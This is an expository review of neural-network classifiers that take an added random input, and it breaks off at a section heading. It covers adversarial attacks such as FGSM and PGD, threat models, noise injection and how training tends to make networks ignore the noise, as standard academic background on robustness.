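# Neural networks with an added random input: do they resist adversarial examples, and do they give usable confidence estimates?

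## What are stochastic classifiers and adversarial examples?

A stochastic classifier is a classifier that can give different answers to the same input on different runs. One way to build one is to give a neural network a vector of random numbers in addition to the item it has to label, such as a photograph. This vector, called the random input and written r, is sampled anew for each run and fed into one of the middle layers. A draw is one sampled value of r together with the single run of the network that uses it. Researchers are interested in these networks because ordinary classifiers often assign high confidence to wrong answers, and because they fail on images that someone has deliberately altered slightly.

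### Layers, scores and probabilities

An ordinary neural network is a chain of functions called layers, each of which takes in the output of the layer before it. For three layers, the notation that Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, use for networks of any depth reduces to

f(x) = φ₃(θ₃, φ₂(θ₂, φ₁(θ₁, x))),

where x is the input and each θ holds the weights of one layer, that is, the numbers that training adjusts. In the plainest design a layer multiplies what it receives by its weights, adds a constant, and sends every resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, commonly one that turns negative values into zero. The numbers that come out of a middle layer are its activations. They are no longer pixels and not yet an answer.

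The final layer produces one score z per class. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier outputs "cat". The formula guarantees that the three numbers add up to 1, but not that answers given 0.67 are correct two-thirds of the time. Li and colleagues caution that some of the literature treats such outputs as probabilities when very often they are not.

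The usual measure of a classifier's error during training is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the number that the network assigns to the correct label. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a horse. Training computes the gradient of this loss, meaning its slope with respect to every weight, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The same calculation also gives the slope with respect to every pixel, which an attacker can use to work out which way to change each pixel to increase the loss.

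Adding the random input turns f(x) into f(x, r). For any fixed value of r, this is an ordinary function of x, so a stochastic classifier is a family of ordinary classifiers, one of which is picked at random at each run. The user can take the label from one draw (a single-draw decision, which makes the answer random) or average the outputs over many draws. Averaging over all values of r would give a fixed function, the averaged classifier, which a finite number of draws approximates. The draws may all give the same output, for example if training sets the weights attached to r to zero. In *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers*, von Oswald, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) fed random seeds to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and they call such a model properly random only if its output varies with the seed for at least one input.

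### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard formal definition, in which an altered version x′ of a natural input x is adversarial if the distance between the two is at most some small ε and the classifier mislabels x′. For images, the distance is most often the largest change to any single pixel value, called the ℓ∞ norm. Much of the evidence in this field comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. The usual limit for these images is 8/255, which means the attacker may change each pixel value by up to eight levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

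The size limit is meant to keep the correct label the same. Without it, an attacker could turn the image into a picture of something else, and a new label would not show that the classifier had made a mistake.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast the attacker's problem as a maximisation. Write S for the set of allowed changes δ, here all those with no entry larger than ε, and y for the correct label. The attacker looks for

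max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y),

where L is the loss. What the attacker really wants is a wrong label, but a label flips all at once and has no useful slope. The loss rises smoothly as the network's score for the right answer falls, so it serves as a stand-in that gradients can climb.

The cheapest way to climb is a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

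x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y)).

The symbol ∇ₓ stands for the slope with respect to the pixels. The method keeps only the sign of each slope and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. One explanation for why such a crude step works is that many invisible changes add up to a large one. Suppose a unit in the network adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and the weights have average size m. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by ε·m·n. This change grows with n, while ε stays the same however many pixels the image has.

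Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are of similar magnitude, randomly shifting each input up or down typically moves the sum by only about ε·m·√n. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 55 times less than the shift from a chosen perturbation. The difference also appeared in training. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained in the normal way misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training on images with random noise of the same maximum size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Training on FGSM examples, now called adversarial training, reduced the rate to 17.9%. The noise was added to the training images and the finished network contained no randomness, so the result does not show what randomness at the time of use might do.

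Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps in place of one large one:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₖ), y))).

At each step the attacker recomputes the slope at the current image, moves every pixel by a small amount α, and then applies the projection Π, which brings any pixel more than ε from its original value back to the limit. In Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the attack used during training starts from a random point inside the allowed region and takes ten steps of 2/255 each within the limit of 8/255. This random start is part of the attack and is unrelated to r. Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of the starting point by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The attack ended at many different altered images, but their losses were similar, with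 no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD.

That conjecture concerned networks whose loss function stays fixed while the attacker follows its gradient to increase the loss. In a stochastic classifier, the gradient changes with each random draw, so the natural way to adapt the attack is to follow the average gradient over many draws.

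### Robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack, and the figure means little unless the attack and the limit on the size of the changes are also reported. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopts a strict definition, which counts an image only if no allowed change leads to a wrong label. Nobody can check this exactly for networks of useful size, since the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. Evaluators therefore run the best attacks they have and count the images that are still labeled correctly. The result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack can lower it, and a weak or badly tuned attack makes any classifier look robust. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tries to reduce this problem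 by running the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, on every entry.

The problem is far from solved for ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, Mądry and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 46% in 2017 with adversarial training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% across the 98 defended models that RobustBench lists for this setting. The most robust of them scored 75.28%, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. The defended models are also less accurate on unaltered images, with a mean clean accuracy of 87.49%, twelve points below that of the best undefended classifier. The highest robust accuracy realistically achievable may be below 100%, because some altered images no longer match their label. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated from a small study with human viewers that this happens to roughly a tenth of the images that AutoAttack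 produces against their best model.

That leaderboard excludes stochastic classifiers. Croce and colleagues admit only networks that compute the same output every time, partly because random numbers make gradient estimates noisy, which can defeat standard attacks without making the network more robust. They also point out that the definition of robustness has to change when the decision varies between runs. Suppose a classifier mislabels an altered image in 30 of 100 draws. The attack succeeds three times in ten if the classifier decides from a single draw, but it may well fail every time if the classifier averages its scores over many draws, since the correct label can still have the highest average. A robust accuracy for a stochastic classifier is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which decision rule the evaluators attacked and how many draws they used.

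### What attackers know

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, means and knowledge. In the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST (2025), a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including a classifier's design and weights, and can compute gradients directly. At the other extreme, a query-only attacker submits inputs and sees either the scores for all classes or just the final label. NIST reports that recent query methods can still fool an ordinary classifier, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries.

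Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list what a defender might reveal or hide. For randomness used when the classifier runs, they distinguish between the distribution and the specific values drawn from it. Any claim that randomness protects a classifier depends mostly on this distinction. An attacker can have every weight of the network and know that the random input r consists of, say, 64 independent Gaussian numbers, yet not know which 64 numbers the next run will use. *Output Randomization* (2021), which proposes a different defence that randomises a classifier's outputs, uses the same distinction in its threat model. Its white-box and query-only attackers both know the type of randomness but not the exact numbers.

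Keeping each run's random numbers secret is legitimate under Kerckhoffs' principle, the field's usual standard, which requires a defence to hold up even when the attacker understands how it works. Carlini and colleagues accept a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh at each run are acceptable, provided that their distribution is public. A fixed random vector added to every output is not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

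The attacker considered here is what the theory of randomised algorithms calls an oblivious adversary. As von Oswald and colleagues define it, this adversary knows the algorithm and the distribution of its random numbers but neither controls the draw nor learns it in advance. The attacker must therefore commit to an altered image before the computer draws r. Despite the name, an oblivious adversary may be strong, because anyone with a copy of the network can sample as many values of r as they like and test an image against all of them. The only thing they don't know is which member of the family will classify the image they submit. An attacker who saw the draw beforehand would face an ordinary fixed network, and one who could set it would pick the value of r that best suits the attack.

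### Two meanings of "randomized neural network"

A search for "randomized neural networks" mostly finds work on networks whose hidden weights are set at random once, before training, and never change, rather than networks with an added random input. The best-known type is the random vector functional link network. *Properties and Potential Applications of Random Functional-Linked Types of Neural Networks* (2023) and *Residual-Guided Randomized Neural Networks* (Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad, 2026) both describe it as a network in which a random, frozen layer computes activations from the input, and training fits only the output weights, which connect the input and those activations to the answer. These networks are attractive because they train quickly. Their last step is linear, so an exact formula gives the best output weights without gradient descent.

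Such a network is deterministic once its weights are set. It always gives the same answer to the same image, so there is no spread of answers to inspect, and a white-box attacker has nothing to guess because the random numbers are part of the weights. Ordinary training also produces a deterministic network, even though the initial weights and the order of the examples are random. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one digit classifier five times with different random seeds and got error rates of 0.77% in four runs and 0.83% in the fifth, but each finished network was a fixed function.

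A classifier that draws a new random input at every run might have two advantages that fixed randomness cannot provide. The first is a usable estimate of confidence. The network that misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM digits had an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers, so its softmax output gave no warning of the errors. Disagreement among many draws might give one. The second is resistance to attack, because a change tailored to some draws may fail on the draw used to classify the image. Both advantages require the classifier's behavior to vary between draws, but in different ways. For a useful confidence estimate, the draws should agree on images the classifier gets right and disagree on those it gets wrong. To resist attack, the classifier should keep giving the correct label across draws, while the small changes that would fool it should differ from draw to draw.

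## How does a random input make a classifier stochastic?

An ordinary classifier becomes stochastic if we append random numbers to the input of one layer. Suppose the early layers turn an image x into a vector h(x) of 256 activations. The computer draws a vector r of, say, 64 independent numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and appends it to h(x). The next layer multiplies the resulting 320-number vector, [h; r], by its weights and adds its biases. The remaining layers run as before and give the output f(x, r).

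### Appending numbers amounts to adding noise

The weight matrix W of the next layer has 320 columns. Write W_h for the 256 columns that multiply the activations and W_r for the 64 that multiply the random input. Then

W[h; r] = W_h h + W_r r.

An ordinary network would compute W_h h alone. The extra term W_r r is Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance W_r W_rᵀ, a matrix that gives the variance of each unit's noise and how the noise in each pair of units varies together. Training adjusts W_r along with the other weights, so it can change which units receive noise, how much they receive, and how the noise is correlated between units. Two units with identical rows in W_r always receive the same noise, and a unit whose row is all zeros receives none. With 64 random numbers, the noise can vary in at most 64 independent directions, however wide the layer is.

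The noise term W_r r does not depend on the image. A sharp photograph of a frog and a blurred one receive noise from the same distribution, and without a nonlinear function after the noise, their scores would vary by the same amount. Suppose a unit replaces negative sums with zero and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the unit's sum without noise is −3, it outputs zero in 99.9% of draws, which removes the noise. If the sum is 3, nearly all the noise passes through. A network could therefore learn to block the noise for clear images and let it through for doubtful ones.

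Nonlinear functions also shift the average. The same unit with a sum of 0 outputs 0 without noise, but 0.40 on average with noise. The averaged classifier is therefore generally a different function from the network with its noise switched off.

### Fixed noise, dropout and random weights

Much of the evidence on stochastic classifiers comes from networks that add noise directly instead of appending a random input. The two designs are algebraically close. *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2020) describes several of the noise-adding networks. Random Self-Ensemble adds independent Gaussian noise to various layers, with a scale set by hand, which corresponds to freezing W_r at a multiple of the identity matrix. Parametric Noise Injection learns the scale, and Learn2Perturb learns a set of scales, but the noise in different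 units stays independent. Eustratiadis and colleagues allow correlated noise by multiplying a standard Gaussian vector by a learned triangular matrix L, which gives the noise covariance LLᵀ. This is equivalent to appending a random input with L as W_r, although they add the noise just before the final linear layer.

In another design, the noise scale depends on the image. The classifier in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) computes a mean and a noise scale from x, adds the scaled noise to the mean, and passes the result to further layers. The noise therefore differs between images even before those layers transform it.

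Dropout, a training technique that sets a random half of a layer's activations to zero, looks quite unlike added noise. Cho (2013), in *Understanding Dropout*, showed that the two have the same form. He gave each hidden unit j an auxiliary stochastic neuron r_j, which has no incoming connections and which the computer samples at every run:

h_j = φ(Σᵢ hᵢ wᵢⱼ + r_j u_j),

where φ is the nonlinear function, the hᵢ are the activations of the layer below, and u_j is a constant that training leaves alone. If r_j is Gaussian, this is noise of fixed scale. For dropout, let r_j be 0 or 1 with equal probability and set u_j to minus infinity. When r_j is 0 the unit works normally. When r_j is 1 its sum falls to minus infinity, and a function that turns negative values into zero outputs zero. The trick works for any φ that approaches zero at minus infinity, and other functions need a different construction.

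Unlike an appended random input, Cho's auxiliary neurons have fixed connection weights. He also wanted randomness mainly for training. For prediction he preferred to approximate the expected output in one run, because averaging many runs is slow and can be imprecise. With dropout, this means halving each unit's outgoing weights, which is exact only for a network with one hidden layer and linear outputs. Leaving dropout on during prediction makes the classifier stochastic. Cho cautions that auxiliary neurons may not be able to reproduce every network with random units.

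Random weights are a looser match. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, worked out what they do to a layer. If the weight from unit i to unit j is Gaussian with mean μᵢⱼ and variance σᵢⱼ², independently of the others, and the incoming activations are aᵢ, then the sum at unit j is Gaussian with

mean Σᵢ aᵢ μᵢⱼ and variance Σᵢ aᵢ² σᵢⱼ².

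With random weights, the noise grows with the incoming activations and vanishes when they are all zero. (The formula also reduces computation, because a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs only 1,000 sampled sums per image instead of a million sampled weights.) But a random bias adds noise that doesn't depend on the activations. Appending r is therefore equivalent to making the next layer's biases random, with correlations that can be learned in training. Because this is not equivalent to making the weights random, results for random weights need some care when applied to it.

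### Noise at the last layer

Suppose there are two classes and the random input enters at the final linear layer. Call the score of the correct class minus the score of the other the margin. It has the form

a(x) + w·r,

where a(x) is the margin without noise and w holds the weights on the random input. The classifier is right when the margin is positive. Let a = 1 and let w have length 2, so that the noise in the margin has standard deviation 2. The margin is then positive in 69% of draws. An attack that lowers a to 0.2 leaves 54%, and a majority vote over many draws still gives the correct label. The majority flips only when a falls below 0, which is exactly where the classifier without noise flips.

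An attacker therefore needs the same change to the image as before to fool the majority vote. Single-draw decisions are less reliable than those of the noiseless classifier, which is right both before and after this attack. A single draw is right 69% of the time before the attack and 54% after it.

The noise does change the confidence. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed two-class networks with Gaussian weights. In their approximation, averaging over the noise is like dividing the margin by √(1 + πs²/8) before converting it to a probability, where s is the standard deviation of the noise in the margin. In the example, this lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.73 to 0.65. Dividing by a positive number cannot change the sign of the margin, so the decision boundary does not move. Kristiadi and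 colleagues count this as an advantage because it lets one add uncertainty to a trained network without losing accuracy. It is a drawback for a defence against attack, because the same boundary has the same adversarial examples near it.

Eustratiadis and colleagues look at single draws and ask how much an attack can raise the probability of an error. They prove that the increase is at most

Δ / (s√(2π)),

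where Δ is the furthest that the attack can move the noiseless margin. With Δ = 0.8 and s = 2 the bound is 0.16, and the actual increase in the example is 0.15. More noise shrinks the bound, but not necessarily for a good reason. With s = 20, a single draw is right 52% of the time before the attack and 50.4% after it, so the attack does little damage to a classifier that was already close to guessing. The training objective of Eustratiadis and colleagues guards against this by also penalising errors on unaltered images.

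With three classes, even noise at the last layer can change which class wins over many draws. Suppose class A always scores 0.5, while B and C score 2z and −2z, where z is a single standard Gaussian number. A wins when there is no noise (z = 0), but with noise it wins only when z is between −0.25 and 0.25. That happens in 20% of draws, and B and C win 40% each. Averaging the softmax outputs also puts A last, at about 0.27 against 0.37 for each of the others, whereas averaging the raw scores still gives A the highest score.

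### How much randomness, and where?

The limits of last-layer noise are a special case of a more general result from work on Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proves that a handful of random numbers can be enough, although researchers had usually assumed that ideally every weight should be random.

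The theorem concerns conditional distributions, which give how likely each possible output is for a given input x. Suppose a continuous function g(η, x) produces the desired distribution, where η consists of m independent Gaussian random numbers. Then a wide enough network with fixed weights and only m Gaussian random variables can approximate g as closely as desired, for all x in a closed and bounded region and all η up to any chosen size. One architecture covered by the theorem takes η and x together as its input. Others have m random biases in a hidden layer.

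The proof combines two older results. The noise outsourcing lemma states that some function g of the input x and independent noise η can always generate the desired distribution. For example, if η is standard Gaussian noise, μ(x) + σ(x)η is Gaussian with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The universal approximation theorem states that a sufficiently wide network can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region. If x and η can be recovered exactly from the output of some layer, the later layers can approximate g. Units that turn negative values into zero would lose part of x, so the construction passes both x and −x through them and subtracts the outputs to recover x.

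When the random input enters at an intermediate layer, h(x) replaces x. The later layers can produce any distribution of this kind that depends on the image only through h(x), but they cannot recover information that the earlier layers discarded.

The proof requires randomness before the final layer, because Gaussian weights in a final linear layer can only give Gaussian outputs, whatever the data look like. It also requires some deterministic units, because a layer in which everything is random can destroy information about x. Sharma and colleagues demonstrated this loss on a one-dimensional problem, where a small network in which every parameter had a standard deviation of at least 0.25 could not match the mean of the data, but a network with one random bias could.

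The random input should usually also have at least as many numbers as the output has dimensions. Filippone and Linhard (2025), in *Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity*, tested this on generators, networks that turn a random vector into artificial data. They trained generators with zero, one or two hidden layers to imitate points scattered over a plane. With one random number, every generator did badly, however complex it was, and with ten, all of them matched the data well.

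Linhard and Filippone (2026), in *Sparsifying Stochasticity, Not Capacity*, compared positions directly. Their target distribution had two separate peaks, which no Gaussian output can match. The table gives the average distance that probability would have to move to turn each network's distribution into the target. By this measure, two independent samples from the target are 0.020 apart.

| Source of randomness | Distance from the true distribution |
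|---|---|
| Random input appended to x | 0.053 |
| One random bias in the first layer | 0.074 |
| One random weight in the first layer | 0.284 |
| All parameters of the output layer | 0.495 |
| One parameter of the output layer | 0.568 |
| None | 0.686 |
| Every parameter, with fixed scales | 5.411 |

The position of the random parameters mattered far more than their number. One random bias early in the network did better than an entire random output layer, and making all parameters random was much worse than making none random. The single random weight did poorly because, as the formula of Kingma and colleagues implies, its noise vanishes when x is zero.

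A Google DeepMind weather model uses a similar design. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, feed a vector of 32 Gaussian numbers into normalisation layers throughout a network of about 180 million parameters. Each draw produces a different global forecast, with 84 values at every point of a fine grid. The outputs far outnumber the random numbers, so the model cannot represent every possible distribution. Alet and colleagues consider the small vector useful because it encourages variations that are coherent across the whole globe. They use it only to represent the unpredictability of the weather itself. To account for what the model has failed to learn, they train four separate networks and combine their forecasts.

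### What the theorem means for classifiers

Class labels are discrete, so no continuous function can generate them from continuous noise, but Sharma and colleagues point out that classification is easier. An ordinary network computes the class probabilities, and a single random number then picks a label according to them. An early random input is therefore not needed just to reproduce how often each label occurs. It can also make the class scores themselves vary in almost any way from draw to draw, but the training data contain labels rather than distributions of scores, so they do not directly specify how the scores should vary.

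The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist. Training may fail to find them, or may shrink W_r to zero and leave a deterministic classifier. The theorem does not imply robustness either. The approximation holds for altered images as well as natural ones, but the function being approximated can be anything, including a classifier that small changes easily fool.

Sharma and colleagues tested partly random networks on eight datasets, using four methods of fitting the weight distributions. Their networks had random weights and biases with learned distributions, not an appended r. On CIFAR-10, a large network with all parameters random classified 94.69% of test images correctly, against 95.61% for the same network with no randomness and 95.70% with only the first layer random. The networks differed more clearly in cross-entropy loss on test images, which also penalises misplaced confidence.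 The loss was 0.214 for the fully random network and 0.187 for both the deterministic network and the one with a random first layer. It was lowest, at 0.168, when the last block of layers and the output layer were random. Making only the output layer random gave no benefit, with a loss of 0.189. The order was the same on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes.

These results are evidence against making the whole network random, but they don't show which layer is best to randomize. With another fitting method, a network with randomness in only the first layer and first block did better than a fully random one. With a third, a network with random first and last layers did slightly better than the fully random one and had 900 times fewer random parameters. On eight standard tabular datasets, Linhard and Filippone found that choosing by chance which parameters to make random worked as well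 as learning which to choose. The position of the random parameters, which was decisive for the two-peaked target, hardly mattered on these datasets.

Adding r at a later layer saves computation. If r enters halfway through the network, the computer calculates h(x) once and repeats only the second half for each new draw of r, whereas adding r at the input requires a full run every time. However, adding r later may make the uncertainty estimates worse. In *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025), restricting the randomness to the last layer of an image classifier barely affected its accuracy, but how much of the network was random had a larger effect on its ability to detect images unlike the training data.

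Noise in early layers has looked better against attacks. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise at different depths of a small network with three convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position of the image, followed by three fully connected ones. They tested it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. Noise in a convolutional layer always protected better than noise in a fully connected one. Under a multi-step gradient attack that could change each pixel by up to a tenth of its range, robust accuracy was 50% with independent noise in the first layer and 26% with independent noise of equal strength in the second. Correlated noise, shaped to match how attacks disturb the activations, raised accuracy to 54% in the second layer but made no real difference in the first,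 where accuracy was 49%.

Preble and colleagues froze all layers up to the noisy one and retrained the rest, so early noise left more of the network free to adapt, which complicates the comparison between layers. Part of the difference may also reflect how much the noise at each position disturbed the attacker's gradients. The measured protection was smaller than that of adversarial training. Against PGD with the same limit, an adversarially trained network kept 74% accuracy, while the network with correlated noise in its second layer kept 57%.

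## Will training use the random input or learn to ignore it?

Ordinary training tends to produce a network that ignores its random input, an outcome known as collapse. The usual training objective favours this. To get outputs that vary with the random input, a designer has to change the objective or prevent the network from suppressing the noise.

### Why the usual objective favours collapse

Training minimises the average loss over the training examples, and with a random input it averages over draws as well. Suppose a network reaches an average loss of 0.30 over all images and all values of r. The loss cannot be above 0.30 for every single value of r, so there is at least one value, r₀, for which the average over all images is 0.30 or less. Feeding the network r₀ every time gives a deterministic classifier that does at least as well:

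min over r of E_x[L(f(x, r), y)] ≤ E_x E_r[L(f(x, r), y)],

where E_x and E_r stand for averages over images and over draws. This is the easy half of Yao's principle, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao published in 1977 and which compares randomised algorithms with deterministic ones.

The inequality allows ties, so it only shows that randomness cannot help. Randomness usually does harm because of the shape of the loss. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so the average loss over varying scores is at least the loss at their mean. With two classes and a margin of 1 in favour of the correct one, the loss is 0.31. If noise moves the margin to 3 in half the draws and to −1 in the other half, the mean margin is still 1, but the average loss rises to 0.68. Gradient descent can lower this average by making the margin depend less on the noise.

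Both arguments assume that training computes the loss separately for each draw. If it first averages the softmax outputs of several draws, the loss in the example is only 0.49. With this averaging, the same noise lowers the loss from 3.05 to 1.98 for an image that the network gets confidently wrong, with a margin of −3. Noise can therefore help under this objective, but it does so by reducing confidence, which a deterministic network can also do by shrinking its scores. *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks by Noise* (2017) proposed a similar training method, which uses several noise samples per example at each step and takes the noise level as given.

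### What happens to the noise during training

The closest experiment to an appended r comes from Levi, Bloch and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Injection as a Probe of Deep Learning Dynamics*. They added one random number to a layer's input and let training adjust the weights w that connect it to the next layer. When the noise is weak, the average loss is approximately

L₀ + (σ²/2) wᵀHw,

where L₀ is the loss without noise, σ² is the variance of the random number, and H is the curvature of the loss with respect to the sums that receive the noise. Where the curvature is positive, the second term is a penalty on w, and each training step shrinks w a little.

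On Fashion-MNIST, very weak noise hardly affected the network, and w drifted at random. With stronger noise, w decayed exponentially. With stronger noise still, the loss rose sharply and then recovered as w decayed, and beyond a certain strength training failed. The network did not learn to use the noise at any of these strengths. The weights behaved in much the same way when Levi and colleagues drew the random numbers once before training and reused them, although a network could in principle have memorised those numbers.

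Collapse is desirable for some purposes. In *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning*, the same four researchers, Levi, Bloch and colleagues (2022), used the random number only to make training harder and set it to zero for testing. A convolutional network correctly classified 91.0% of Fashion-MNIST test images when trained without noise, 91.0% with moderate noise, and 89.0% with noise strong enough to make the loss rise sharply at first.

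Learned noise scales also shrink almost to zero. *Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) gives each layer a learned coefficient that sets the size of the noise relative to the spread of the layer's weights. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, every coefficient started at 0.25 and ended between 0.001 and 0.009. This happened even though the coefficients were exempt from weight decay, a common penalty on large weights that would also have pushed them towards zero.

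### An objective that makes randomness pay

Yao's inequality concerns the average loss over inputs, but randomness can help if the aim is to do well on the worst input. Suppose two inputs, A and B, are equally common, and a network is too small to handle both. With one value of r it gets A right and B wrong, and with another it gets B right and A wrong. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, always using the same value gives an average loss of 0.5 and a worst-case loss of 1. Choosing between the two values with equal probability leaves the average at 0.5, but the expected loss is then 0.5 on each input, so the worst case is also 0.5.

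Von Oswald and colleagues state this in general form as their Proposition 1. It assumes that the set of possible inputs is closed and bounded and that the loss is continuous. It also needs one set of weights and several seeds (their name for values of r) that meet two conditions:

- Each seed, held fixed, gives a network whose worst-case loss M is as low as any deterministic network of the same design can achieve.
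- No single input is a worst case for all of these seeds.

A network that picks one of the seeds at random then has a strictly lower worst-case expected loss than every deterministic one. On any input, each seed's loss is at most M, so the average is at most M. The average could equal M only if the input were a worst case for every seed, which the second condition rules out.

The proposition does not apply to a network that can solve every input with a fixed seed. Its loss is at the minimum on every input, so every input counts as a worst case for every seed, and randomness cannot lower the loss.

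Finding the worst input is hard when inputs are discrete, as in language. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore use a softer objective, which needs no search:

[ (1/n) Σᵢ ( (1/m) Σⱼ L(f(xᵢ, rⱼ), yᵢ) )^q ]^(1/q).

For each of n inputs, training averages the loss over m seeds and raises the result to the power q, then averages over the inputs. With q = 1 this is the ordinary objective. As q grows, the inputs with the highest losses dominate the average. In the example with A and B, taking the q-th root of this average gives both the fixed seed and the random choice a score of 0.5 at q = 1. The fixed seed's score rises to 0.71 at q = 2 and 0.99 at q = 100, while the random choice stays at 0.5.

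L has to be averaged over seeds before it is raised to the power q. With m = 1, the objective averages L^q over inputs and seeds, so the argument about r₀ applies with L^q in place of L, and using the seed again does not improve the objective. In the experiments, even a small m above 1 gave better results than a fixed seed.

### Three small tasks

Von Oswald and colleagues tested the new objective on small transformers. In the first two tasks, they appended the seed to every input token rather than adding it at an intermediate layer. They compared networks that received varying seeds with networks that received the same seed every time, and trained both kinds with the ordinary objective and with the new one.

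In the first task, associative recall, the network read up to 20 keys, each paired with five random bits, and then had to return the bits for one key. Its memory was too small to hold all the pairs. A deterministic rule, such as keeping the first M of N pairs, fails on every query about a later pair, whereas keeping M pairs at random succeeds with probability M/N on any query.

With q = 1, the network learned to ignore the seed, and it got each sequence either right for essentially all seeds or wrong for all of them. Its outputs began to vary with the seed at around q = 16, and at q = 32 every sequence had some chance of success. With q = 100, a majority vote over many seeds was nearly perfect even on hard sequences. A vote can succeed even when most draws fail, as long as the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one.

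In the second task, the network had to colour the ten vertices of a ring with three colours so that neighbours differed. Each vertex could exchange information only with its neighbours, and the network had too few layers for the vertices to coordinate fully. With q = 1, the network again coloured a given ring correctly for every seed or for none. Above q = 3, varying the seed gave a clear advantage, and majority voting brought the success rate close to 100%. Giving the network a random input to process also worked better than fixing the seed and drawing the colours at random from the output probabilities, even when the fixed-seed network was trained with the same objective.

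The third task was to search a 5-by-5 grid for a hidden treasure. The agent had 25 steps to explore, then 25 more from the same starting corner to use what it had learned. Here the seed was a random vector at the start of the sequence. Von Oswald and colleagues trained the agent with an evolutionary method and tried every treasure position to find the worst one, instead of using a power q. The agent trained for average reward followed the same path whatever the seed. The agent trained for the worst case explored the cells in different orders, did much better on badly placed treasures, and came close to the other agent on average. A fixed-seed agent did not train properly on the worst-case objective, so the grid results lack the comparison that would best isolate the effect of randomness.

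Using m seeds multiplies memory and running time by roughly m. The experiments used m = 30 for recall and m = 10 for the other two tasks. In the reported results, "hard" inputs are usually those at the 95th percentile of difficulty, which are easier than the worst case.

A more important difference for image classifiers is that the adversary in these tasks chooses among valid inputs, such as a ring or query the network handles badly, instead of slightly altering an image. The networks were also deliberately too small for their tasks, whereas image classifiers can often fit their training images almost perfectly. Using r can therefore do little to improve either objective on unaltered images. It might help more on attacked images, since even the most robust network on RobustBench misclassifies about a quarter of them. But Proposition 1 would help there only if different draws of r made the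 network fail on different alterations of the same image.

### Does adversarial training prevent collapse?

Adversarial training optimizes for worst-case images, and it does preserve some of the noise. When Rakin and colleagues combined it with their learned noise, the coefficients of the first five layers ended between 0.05 and 0.77, while those of the other fifteen still fell to 0.033 or less. Clean accuracy under adversarial training was 84.9% with the noise and 83.8% without it, so the noise did not lower accuracy in this comparison. Ordinary training reached 92.1%.

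The noise may have survived training because it disturbs the attack that produces the training examples, and a network can lower its training loss by weakening that attack. This would be a less useful reason than the one Proposition 1 suggests. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that earlier combinations of randomness and adversarial training choose the altered image using a single sampled seed, rather than the loss averaged over seeds. If the training attack used the exact draw that would classify the image, the argument about r₀ would apply again and noise would bring no benefit. One experiment by Rakin and colleagues fits the explanation that noise survives by weakening the attack. When they switched the noise off while generating the attacks, the coefficients of 19 layers fell to 0.006 or less, the remaining one grew to 5.9, and clean accuracy dropped to 71.0%.

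### Forcing the noise to stay

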